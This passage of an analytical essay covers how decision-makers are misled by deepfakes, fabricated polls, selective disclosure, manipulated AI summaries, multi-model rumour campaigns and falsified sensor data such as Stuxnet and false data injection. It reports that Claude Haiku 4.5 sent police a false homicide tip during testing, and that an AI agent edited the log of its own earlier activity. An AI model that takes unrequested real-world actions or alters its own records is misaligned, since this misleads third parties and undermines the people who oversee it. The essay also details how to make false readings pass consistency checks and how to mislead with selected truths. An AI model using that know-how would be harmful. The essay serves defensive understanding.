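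In the first experiment, 42% of the people who accepted that the video was fake mentioned the warning when explaining why, while 62% mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect. Many apparently relied on their own inspection of the video, although people in the second experiment who received no warning rated the real and fake videos almost equally likely to be deepfakes.

Later studies found similar results. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) tested warnings about a deepfake witness who accuses someone else of a crime, and found that they work no better when people are also given reasons to distrust the witness. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on experiments in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the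 clips were fake, and fact-checks did not undo all of the damage. Emotion may be part of the explanation. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants and found that deepfakes heighten emotions, which may not subside when someone learns that a video is false.

A fuller correction may do better than a label. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals on 443 people. The deepfakes reduced stated voting intention by up to 20% in some cases, and also planted false memories. But in a follow-up with 300 people, they had no measurable lasting effect on beliefs or memories after a debriefing. Study participants get a careful explanation from the people who made the fake, though, and most victims of a forgery cannot expect one.

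If the officer learns late that the certificate was forged, her belief should return to 80%. These results suggest that it might stay somewhat higher, even after she discards the certificate.

### Invented figures and an invented witness

Fabricators can invent data without having to imitate anyone's face. In the summer of 2026, an unknown polling firm, Median Strategies, released surveys of two American elections and later confessed that it had made them up. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* identifies the man behind the firm as Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. The firm called the operation a "short-term social experiment" on misinformation.

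One survey gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Many people already considered Hong the clear favourite, so the figure fitted what they expected. Crowley won by half a percentage point. In Los Angeles, the firm put Mayor Karen Bass almost 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman. Bass posted the result as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum", then deleted the post after the poll turned out to be bogus.

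A poll is very easy to imitate because readers normally see only a few percentages and a firm's name. They would need records of the interviews to check it, and a candidate who likes the result has little reason to ask for them. The firm's lack of a track record should have raised doubts, but once a mayor had repeated the figure, many people would have seen it attributed to her. The Wisconsin result alone could not expose the fraud either, because Hong had also been the general favourite and honest pollsters make mistakes.

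Written testimony is just as easy to fabricate. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about the killing. It claimed in the form that the sender remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

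Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change that view. The police would have received the same words either way. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* reports that the department's system flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the centre that vets such information. The tip was blocked even though it was plausibly worded and came through the proper form. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it.

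### The effect on genuine recordings

A target who learns about cases like these will start to doubt genuine evidence as well. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), by the philosopher Don Fallis, explains why the evidence itself also becomes weaker. When convincing fakes are common, a video of an event is more likely to exist even if the event never happened. Each video therefore has a lower likelihood ratio and carries less information, and this includes genuine videos if viewers cannot tell them from the fakes.

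Suppose that an operator at the plant films the hissing valve on his phone and sends the video straight to the officer. The forged certificate has already taken her to 72 to 1 that the vessel is sound. She thinks that such a video would reach her in 20% of months when the vessel is unsound, and in 0.2% of months when it is sound and the noise has some harmless cause. The video then has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of a fault. Now suppose that, in any month without a genuine video, there is some chance that a person with a grudge would make a fake one:

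| Chance of a fake | Likelihood ratio for a fault | Belief that the vessel is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 42% |
| 1% | 17 | 81% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 96% |

In the first two rows she shuts the plant down. In the last row she keeps it running, although the video is real and the vessel is corroded. She makes this mistake because she suspects the video but not the certificate. If she allowed a 10% chance of forgery for both, she would end at about 90% and stop the plant.

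Regina Rini describes a less direct loss in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). Most of what people know comes from the testimony of others, and she argues that recordings help keep that testimony honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a particular false account. More often, the possibility of being recorded gives witnesses a reason to be truthful and careful. If anyone can dismiss a recording as fake, that reason weakens, even in disputes where no recording exists. The plant manager will be more careful about what he tells the officer if he thinks an operator may have filmed the valve, but less careful if he can call the footage fake.

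The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the usual term for this benefit to the guilty, the *liar's dividend*. People may also disbelieve a recording without encouragement from the person in it. In January 2021, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a video he had posted himself, conceding the election, was a deepfake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, which tested whether politicians gain support by falsely denying real scandals. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians. Some responses stressed that nobody could know what was true any more, while others blamed opponents and appealed to supporters' loyalty. Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician and worked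 better than apologising or keeping quiet. They were effective against written reports of a scandal but largely ineffective against video.

This was reassuring about recordings when the surveys were done, but they predate today's video generators, and the protection presumably depends on people believing that video is hard to fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's results are less reassuring. In their second experiment, telling people that the real video was a deepfake cut the share who judged Carter guilty because of it from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the third, the same false label made little difference (83.3% against 78.9%). A label that seems to come from a platform may also influence people more than a denial by the accused.

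In the second experiment, generic warnings lowered ratings of guilt for both the deepfake and the real recording, without making people more likely to think that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such warnings at all.

### Did people ever trust the recording itself?

Several philosophers think these fears are exaggerated. Keith Raymond Harris argues in *Video on Demand* (2021) that a video's power as evidence has never come from its content alone. People may doubt a realistic video from a dubious source and accept a poor one from a source they trust, and he expects this to continue. Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), adds that people have manipulated photographs for as long as they have taken them. In his view, much of the reliability we credit to the camera came from social norms about making and sharing recordings.

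The history of forged letters supports the view that better video software may change less than people fear. Letters have always been easy to forge, yet courts and companies still rely on them because they can ask who sent a letter and hold that person responsible. The study of homemade political deepfakes also gives some support. It presented the same invented scandals as video, synthetic audio and plain text, and the videos were not consistently more effective than the text, which suggests that a written lie may do nearly as much harm.

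The difficulty with this reply is that people need a way to recognise a trusted source. The Arup employee trusted his finance chief and relied on his face and voice to identify him. The officer relies on the inspector's stamp in the same way. A fabricator who can copy these signs exploits the habit of trusting the right people. Signed recordings and court rules on authentication are meant to identify a source by signs that are harder to copy.

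Relying on sources also puts people without an established reputation at a disadvantage. The officer can trust a recording from a newspaper or a government inspector because of their reputation, but the operator filming on his phone has none. Until recently he did not need one, because the officer could see the valve for herself in his video. If she now believes only established sources, she will set the video aside and go back to the plant's own records, where the manager has put the forged certificate.

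## True reports, selectively passed on

A phone call to the inspector would expose a forged certificate, but no such call would expose the filtered summary of staff reports, because everything in it is true. The problem is that the safety officer has not seen six of the reports. The value of a selection of true reports depends on how someone chose them and on what the reader knows about that choice.

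### Four passes out of ten

The plant's reactor has a relief valve, which opens to let gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous. Suppose a safe valve passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe valve with probability 0.5. A technician runs ten tests, and the valve passes four and fails six. The plant manager forwards only the four passing results to the officer.

She may assume these are the whole record. On that assumption, each pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the valve is safe as if it is unsafe, so four passes have a likelihood ratio of 1.8⁴, or about 10.5. If she was 80% confident that the valve was safe, she becomes almost 98% confident and keeps the plant running.

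Now suppose she knows that the technician ran ten tests, and that the manager sends her four passes whenever he has four to send. She should compare how often each kind of valve would produce at least four passes. A safe valve does so almost every time, and an unsafe one does so 83% of the time. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.2, so her confidence rises only to 83%.

The six failures would have been much stronger evidence than the passes. The probability of the full record is proportional to 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶ if the valve is safe and to 0.5¹⁰ if it is not, a ratio of about 0.0007. Had she seen the full record, her confidence that the valve is safe should have fallen from 80% to well under 1%.

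She can be badly wrong even if the manager hides very little. This table gives the value of four chosen passes for different numbers of tests, again on the assumption that he sends four whenever he can:

| Tests run | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the valve is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.5 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 95% |
| 6 | 2.9 | 92% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 80% |

One extra test cuts the ratio by more than half, and two lower her confidence below the 95% she needs to run the plant. With twenty tests, nearly any valve will pass at least four, so she learns almost nothing from seeing four passes.

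She needs to know the manager's rule for forwarding reports as well as the number of tests. If he forwards every pass he has, four passes out of ten mean six failures, and the ratio is 0.0007 instead of 1.2. The same four reports can therefore be good evidence that the valve is safe, almost no evidence, or overwhelming evidence that it is unsafe.

### A judge who knows the scheme

Filtering can work even on people who know about it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who controls what a decision-maker learns can influence the decision, even if the decision-maker is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the other person is doing and why.

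In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

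An investigation that always revealed the truth would get the prosecutor convictions in 30% of cases. He does better with one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating report, she knows that the chance of guilt is 50%, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

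The model assumes that she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely. This assumption matters little, because the prosecutor could make her strictly prefer to convict by choosing an investigation that clears slightly more of the innocent.

She would gain nothing by ignoring the prosecutor. If she acquitted everyone regardless of the reports, she would decide 70 cases out of 100 correctly. If she follows the reports, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, which also makes 70. The investigation gives her real information, but the prosecutor has designed it so that she doesn't benefit from it.

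Her average belief has not changed either. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, so her average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is where she started. This holds for any investigation. If a rational judge expected a report to raise her belief on average, she would already have a reason to raise it before reading it, so any report that might raise her belief must also be able to lower it.

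The judge would acquit at 30% anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing when her belief in the defendant's guilt drops to zero, but he wins a conviction when it rises to 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can generally gain this way if he has something he would want the receiver to know and a slight change in her belief would not change what she does. People who choose between a few options, such as running a plant or stopping it, nearly always meet the second condition.

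For a yes-or-no decision like this one, the most the sender can achieve is easy to calculate. He should bring the receiver's belief exactly to her threshold as often as possible, and to zero the rest of the time. Since her average belief must equal her prior, the greatest possible frequency is:

prior ÷ threshold

For the judge, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. The safety officer starts at 80% and needs 95%, so a manager who could design the inspections could get her to run the plant in up to about 84% of months (0.8 ÷ 0.95). His inspection would pass every sound vessel and about 21% of unsound ones. With a perfect inspection, she would run the plant in 80% of months. Her high threshold protects her fairly well here, because the manager gains only about four months in a hundred, while the prosecutor doubled his convictions.

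These results depend on strong assumptions. The sender must choose an investigation before he knows what it will find, the receiver must know which one he chose, and the sender cannot then distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think some institutions come close to meeting these conditions. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a randomised trial before enrolling any patients.

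The manager with the ten valve tests does not fit the model, because he looks at the results and then hides some. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that hiding results would not matter if the officer knew which tests he had ordered and could verify whatever he sent her. They also show that a sender could not gain more than their model allows by communicating in any other way, whether or not he can commit in advance. Both results assume, however, that the receiver understands the game she is playing.

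The rule that average belief cannot move protects only readers who know how someone selected their evidence. The manager can find four passes whenever the valve is safe and 83% of the time when it is not, so if 80% of valves are safe, he can send four passes in about 97% of months. An officer who takes them for the whole record will be almost 98% confident each time that the valve is safe, so her average belief will be at least 94%.

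### When the sender may interfere

In practice, the officer may know how the inspector works but suspect that the manager sometimes overrules him. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies senders whose commitment is weak in this way.

In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and has the central bank report on whether the economy is good or bad. Good and bad are equally likely. The firm makes a large investment of 2 units if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75%, a small one of 1 unit if the chance is between 25% and 75%, and none if it is 25% or lower. The head of state announces how the bank will prepare its report. With some probability the bank follows that method, and otherwise she dictates the message. The firm cannot tell which has happened.

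| Probability that the bank is independent | Best report for the head of state | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right three times out of four | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | Always right, if she does not interfere | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Just under 2/3 | No report can persuade | 1 | 0.25 |

If the bank is fully independent, she chooses a report that is just accurate enough to persuade the firm. If the bank is independent only two times in three, that report would not persuade the firm, because it would know that some of the good news came from her. She has to order a completely accurate report instead. The firm then hears good news whenever the economy is good and one time in three when it is bad, so good news brings its belief that the economy is good to exactly 75%.

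The firm earns more in this case than with a bank it can fully trust, because the head of state has to provide better information to overcome its suspicion. But if the bank becomes even slightly less independent, no report can raise the firm's belief to 75%. The firm then makes the small investment whatever the report contains, so the head of state loses all influence.

The officer's position is similar. In the earlier calculation, no inspection certificate could persuade her once she put the chance of forgery above about 15%. That inspector sometimes certified unsound vessels by mistake. An inspector who never made mistakes would raise the limit to about 21%, so a manager whom she distrusts moderately has a reason to hire a better one. If she puts the chance of forgery above that higher limit, even a perfect inspector is useless to both of them.

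The theory assumes that the firm knows how likely interference is, but the officer has to guess. Whoever is interfering has good reason to make her underestimate it.

### Silence as bad news

An older result suggests that filtering should fail completely. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a sender who, as Kamenica and Gentzkow describe it, must tell the truth but may leave things out. If the receiver is sceptical enough, the sender ends up disclosing everything.

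Suppose the manager knows how many of the ten tests the valve passed, and can either prove the score to the officer or say nothing. The officer thinks every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If managers always kept quiet, she would assume the average score of 5, so a manager with a score of 6 or more would do better to reveal it. Once those managers speak, silence implies a score between 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so managers with 3, 4 or 5 passes will want to speak too. Silence now implies a score of 0, 1 or 2, and the process continues until only a manager with no passes has nothing to gain by speaking.

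The officer can use this by treating every missing result as a failure. If the manager sends four passes out of ten, she assumes six failures and shuts the plant down. A manager with nine passes would therefore send all nine, and the officer would learn the true score even though she has no power to demand it.

She can do this only if she knows that the missing results exist. Suppose that she starts out 97% confident that the vessel is sound, because it is new, and that one test would show for certain whether it is. The manager shows her a pass but hides a failure. If the technician tests the vessel every month, she can infer from silence that it failed. If he skips the test in 30% of months, silence has a ratio of 0.3 and her confidence falls to about 91%, so she still stops the plant. If he skips it in 80% of months, the ratio is 0.8 and her confidence stays at about 96%. The plant then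 keeps running after a failed test, because she attributes the manager's silence to a skipped test.

The staff reports are easier to handle. If an operator writes one after each of forty shifts and the summary is marked as covering thirty-four, the decision-maker can ask about the other six. Without that number, she can't tell from the summary whether any reports are missing.

A summary also leaves things out for good reasons. The officer uses one because she has no time to read forty reports, and most of what it omits will be trivial. If she treated every omission as a hidden fault, no summary could reassure her. But someone who wants to mislead her can hide six complaints among hundreds of omitted remarks about weather, overtime and broken lockers.

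Scepticism also requires knowing what the sender wants. The officer knows that the manager wants the plant to run, so she can assume that anything he leaves out would count against running it. But she may not know whether an AI system's summaries are biased, or in which direction, and then she cannot tell which worst case to assume.

Finally, the sender must be unable to fake the missing results. If the manager can have the test rig record ten passes whatever the valve does, the officer will receive a complete record, with no missing results to make her sceptical.

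### What people do about missing evidence

Even when the conditions are right, people may not be sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which senders could disclose private information or keep quiet. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on how they were doing. On average, senders predicted this accurately, and those who expected receivers to be lenient withheld more.

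In Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, and added others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that any hidden number was below 100, and 70 on average.

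In one round the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. People who guessed "above" saw only the four high numbers, which average 130. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives the right answer, 110. The 74 people who had to work this out gave an average estimate of about 119. A control group of 38, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave an average estimate of 110.

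Most participants whose answers followed a stable pattern either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them and averaged only the numbers on the screen.

Enke also investigated why so many people ignored the hidden numbers. A line on the screen telling people to remember the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half, which should not have happened if the correction was simply too hard. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the error, although working out a hidden number was no harder than before. Both results suggest that the hidden numbers often did not come to mind at all. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference, which fits poorly with what Jin and colleagues found, although the two studies used quite different tasks.

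Unlike Enke's participants, the officer does not know the selection rule. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested how much that matters. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, returning each before drawing the next. It showed the participant every red ball it drew but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many balls in the urn were red.

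Three groups of 62 students received different instructions. The correct answer was 60 about a third of the time, so a much higher share of such guesses means that people were ignoring the selection:

| What participants knew | Share of guesses that the urn held 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule for showing balls | 31.3% |
| That some balls were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% |

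People who knew the rule corrected for it well, even if they had studied little statistics. Telling people only that some balls were hidden barely helped. The second group was as confident as those who knew the rule, and its confidence grew from round to round. By the end, many had seen almost nothing but red balls, although they knew no urn was more than 60% red.

López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people who do not know the selection rule cannot easily reason about all the possible rules, so they proceed as if there were none. That may be a reasonable way to cope with uncertainty, but the uncertainty should at least have made them less confident. More reflective participants applied the shortcut more consistently and so were more likely to overestimate.

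A note at the foot of the officer's page saying that the summary omits some reports would therefore probably help her little, but one saying that it omits all reports about valve noise might help her a great deal. The participants in these experiments were estimating averages and proportions for modest payments and, unlike her, could not ask for the hidden items. But she would have to think of asking, and Enke's results suggest that many people would not.

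Selection can mislead people even when all the evidence is public. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), the philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner model a community of scientists who test whether a new treatment is better than an old one. It is better, but some studies suggest the opposite by chance. A propagandist passes those studies on to policymakers, who also hear from some of the scientists. He doesn't invent or suppress any results. But the policymakers update on each result without allowing for his selection, so they can become convinced that the old treatment is better even while the scientists reach the correct conclusion.

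Small studies make the propagandist's work easier. If the new treatment works for 60% of patients, about 17% of studies with ten patients will find that it worked for fewer than half of their patients. With a hundred patients, fewer than 2% will. Like the officer with the four passes, the policymakers mistakenly count each study at full value without asking how many others the propagandist looked through.

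### AI systems as intermediaries

An AI system that retrieves or summarises documents constantly selects what to include, and its selections can distort the picture without anyone intending it. Alessa, Somane and colleagues tested five families of language models in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* and found that the models' output changed the sentiment of the source material in 26.42% of cases. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an account of the same research, reports that the altered summaries affected what users did. The officer's summary might therefore make the staff's complaints sound milder even if nobody has tampered with the system.

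*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, examined deliberate manipulation. The researchers used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a language model answers from them. People and AI agents made decisions in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answer. Some used a neutral system, while others used one that drew on corrupted sources and had secret instructions to reframe whatever it retrieved.

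Manipulation lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points and that of AI agents by up to 28. Even after the researchers disclosed the manipulation, only 60% of the people affected recognised that their system had been manipulated, while 30% of people reported manipulation where there was none. By those figures, a person's report of manipulation has a likelihood ratio of only 2. AI agents were much more likely than people to correct an initial decision when they received new evidence (93% against 40%), but they also raised more false alarms (48%).

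The manipulation in *The Illusion of Choice* combined planted falsehoods with slanted presentation, so it does not show how much harm filtering alone would have done. The paper describes itself as an initial study, and the figures of 50 and 28 points are the largest drops it found, not typical ones.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, came closer to pure filtering. They took real Twitter posts about six news events, including the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. They used posts that earlier researchers had labelled as true as material for promoting false or unverified rumours about the same events.

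A team of language models then tried to make each rumour believable without stating anything false. One model, the "writer", drafted an account from true fragments. An "editor" divided it into separate posts and arranged them to suggest causes and connections that did not exist. A "director" judged whether the result would mislead a reader, checked that each fragment was true, and sent weak drafts back. Separate fake accounts published the posts among ordinary traffic. Another language model, acting as a neutral analyst, then tried to work out what had happened.

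Analysts built on the eight proprietary models accepted the false story in 74.4% of cases on average, and those built on the six open-weight models did so in 70.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% to 91.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, because a model that looks harder for connections will find more false ones. Their evidence comes from the open-weight models. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trained to reason at length accepted the false story more often than ordinary versions of the same size. In one pair, the rates were 79.2% and 67.1%. The proprietary models showed the opposite pattern. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model accepted the story 85.5% of the time and the largest 65.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in the study, had the lowest rate, so these averages may overstate the danger to current systems.

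The attack depended heavily on teamwork. For the rumours about Charlie Hebdo, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the team and measured the effect:

| Attacking team | Cases in which the analyst accepted the false story |
|---|---|
| Full team | 77.0% |
| No editor | 69.7% |
| No debate with the director | 63.5% |
| One model doing all the work | 26.8% |

Choosing true material that misleads therefore seems difficult, and a single careless attempt usually fails. But a model can do this work, and a fabricator who can run one model can usually run several.

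Passing the analysts' conclusions to another judge gave little protection. Both a majority vote among the analysts and another AI model with access to the original posts accepted the false story more than half the time. The analysts had all read the same selected posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

The study has limits as a test of filtering. The writer could reword true material in vague or general terms, so some posts may have misled through their wording rather than what they left out. Another language model, not a person, checked whether the fragments were true. The study was a text-only simulation, and Hu and colleagues did not test any defences.

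When the researchers varied the number of posts shown to one model, the attack worked best with 11 to 15. With fewer, the model had too little to build the false story from, and with 16 to 20 it began to detect contradictions. They tested only one model and one event, but the result gives the officer a reason to ask now and then for all forty staff reports instead of the summary. A manager who has to show her most of the reports will find it harder to keep them consistent with a sound vessel.

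## Falsified logs and sensor readings

A safety officer will probably give more weight to a pressure log than to anything the staff write, because an operator may mishear a hissing valve or decide not to mention it, while a sensor takes a reading every few seconds regardless of what the plant manager wants it to show. This is usually sensible, but someone can change a reading at any of the several stages it goes through before she sees it.

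### Why people trust instruments

A sensor reading is more like Grice's photograph than his drawing, because it depends on the pressure in the vessel and not on anyone's wish to inform the officer. Engineers can also measure how often an instrument is wrong by testing it against a known pressure, which is hard to do with a witness.

Suppose such tests show that the sensor reads normal in 99% of hours when the pressure is normal, and in 0.1% of hours when it is too high. A normal reading then has a likelihood ratio of 990, compared with 18 for the inspection certificate. If the officer allows a 1% chance that someone would supply a normal reading whatever the pressure, the sensor's ratio falls to about 90, while the same allowance lowers the certificate's ratio only from 18 to about 15. The possibility of tampering therefore removes more of the evidential value of a more accurate instrument.

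The usual reliability figures describe accidental faults. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) explain that engineers have often assumed errors stay within certain limits or follow a known probability distribution. An attacker does not have to keep to either. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) found a similar assumption in the electricity industry, where the calculations that keep a grid running rely on an earlier check to have caught nearly all large errors.

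Someone who wants to falsify the plant's pressure record can act at five points:

- the quantity measured: he lowers the pressure while the sensor takes its reading and raises it again afterwards
- the sensor: he adjusts it so that it reads low
- the transmission: he replaces the readings on their way to the computer
- the stored log: he edits the figures later, as an AI agent has done with the record of its own earlier activity
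- the display: he leaves the log alone but makes the screen show a different curve.

Comparing two of these points shows only what changed between them. If the officer compares the chart with the stored log, she will notice if the chart is false, but not if someone had already edited the log. Tamper-evident logs make later edits visible, but they don't show whether a reading was false when it was recorded. If she reads the gauge at the vessel herself, she no longer depends on the transmission, the log or the display, but she still depends on the sensor.

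### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructs two attacks from its code. Both aimed to damage the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but they hid the damage from the operators in different ways.

Stuxnet's older attack raised the gas pressure in Iran's centrifuges. The centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system that isolated failing machines and released excess gas through exhaust valves. Stuxnet's code placed itself between this system's control program and the sensors and valves. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build. The operators' screens, the automatic alarms and the control program all received the recording. The control program kept running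 but could no longer move the valves.

The exhaust valves were harder to deal with, because separate pressure controllers operated them. Langner suspects that the attackers changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers would register any pressure as normal. If he is right, the attack falsified the readings both at the sensors and in transmission.

The loop was detectable because real pressure readings fluctuate, so a sequence that repeats exactly every 21 seconds, or about 170 times an hour, cannot be genuine. But someone would have had to look for the repetition, and nobody has a reason to do that when the values on the screen appear normal.

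The newer attack, from 2009, raised the speed of the centrifuges' rotors from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and then sped them up again. Langner found that Stuxnet only suspended the normal control program during this attack, although many accounts say that it replayed recorded values here too. The suspended program could not update the speeds in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed them would have gone on showing the figures from before the attack. The frozen figures looked right because rotor speed is constant in normal operation.

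Staff could have noticed this attack without instruments, because the attackers falsified the readings but did not mask the noise of the centrifuges. Langner points out that experienced workers would have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up together if they had taken off their protective headsets in the hall.

The operators at Natanz were also used to centrifuges failing, so one more failure was weak evidence of sabotage. Langner believes the attackers deliberately limited the damage, because engineers would have investigated the sudden loss of hundreds of machines and found the cause fairly easily. An anti-virus company came across Stuxnet in 2010 because the newer version behaved strangely on ordinary Windows computers, not because of a suspicious reading.

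It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner had no information on how many controllers it infected, and he accepts that the problems international inspectors reported in 2009 could have had a different cause.

### False readings that agree with one another

Operators can check readings against each other, because physical laws connect the quantities they measure. Electricity companies do this routinely. Their control centres collect readings from across the grid, calculate the state of the grid that fits them best, and look for readings that do not fit. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest version with the equation

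z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of quantities the operators want to know, z is the list of meter readings, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a matrix, or table of numbers, used to calculate what each meter should read for any values of x.

For example, when two water pipes join into one, three meters can measure the flow in the first pipe, the flow in the second and the total. If the true flows are 6 and 3 litres per second, accurate meters read 6, 3 and 9. Here x contains the two flows, and H specifies that the third reading should be their sum.

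The control centre estimates the true flows by finding the pair that best fits the readings. It then calculates the *residual*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated flows would produce. Meters make small errors even when nobody has tampered with them, so the alarm sounds only if the residual is above a threshold.

| Readings | Estimated flows | Residual on each meter |
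|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 and 9 | 6 and 3 | 0 |
| 4, 3 and 9 | 4.67 and 3.67 | 0.67 |
| 4, 3 and 7 | 4 and 3 | 0 |

In the second row, an attacker has changed the first reading from 6 to 4. The readings no longer add up, so the control centre knows something is wrong, but it cannot tell which meter is at fault because the residual is the same size on all three. The true flows could be 6 and 3 with a false first reading, 4 and 5 with a false second reading, or 4 and 3 with a false total.

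In the third row, the attacker has also changed the total. The readings agree exactly, so the control centre accepts an estimate that is 2 litres per second too low.

Liu and colleagues prove that this works in general. Let a be the list of amounts the attacker adds to the readings, and c the error he wants to introduce into the estimate. If he chooses

a = Hc

then the control centre's estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

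(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

This is the residual the unaltered readings would have had, so the false readings pass the test if the unaltered ones would have. In the example, c is (−2, 0) and a is (−2, 0, −2). The false readings go undetected because they are exactly what untampered meters would show if the first flow really were 4.

With m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find such a change. For the pipes this is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so any two meters are enough. If he controls the meters on the two separate pipes, he can report 8 and 1, which still add up to the unchanged total of 9.

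An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise may need far fewer than the number given by the formula. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test network with 1,122 meters, for which the formula gives more than 800. The attacker usually needed only ten meters to introduce a chosen error into one quantity.

They also stress that the attack is difficult in practice. The attacker must be able to alter the meters or their readings. He must also know H, which depends on the grid's layout and which companies usually keep secret. The proof also assumes a simplified, linear model of a grid. But the AI system that collects the readings at the chemical plant could learn from past data how they relate to each other, and it would need no further access to change them.

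Agreement between meters is good evidence against accidental faults, because two faulty meters will rarely err by exactly the amounts that cancel out. But an attacker who controls both meters can choose errors that cancel, so agreement is poor evidence against tampering.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Fawzi and colleagues studied when a receiver can work out the true state of a physical system even though some sensor readings are false. In their model, the attacker controls a fixed set of sensors and can make them report anything. The receiver knows how the system behaves, but not which sensors the attacker controls.

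No method can always correct false sensor readings when half or more of the sensors are false. If five of the ten gauges on a vessel show a safe pressure and five show a dangerous one, and an attacker might control five of them, either group could be false and no calculation can determine which. With p sensors, the largest number of false ones that a method can always correct is p/2 − 1, rounded up to a whole number, which is two out of five, four out of ten and nineteen out of forty.

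In almost all linear systems, the receiver can reach this maximum by collecting readings for long enough, because it can also check them against how the system changes over time. With a single set of readings, a receiver can correct for q false sensors only if every possible change in the true state would alter more than 2q readings.

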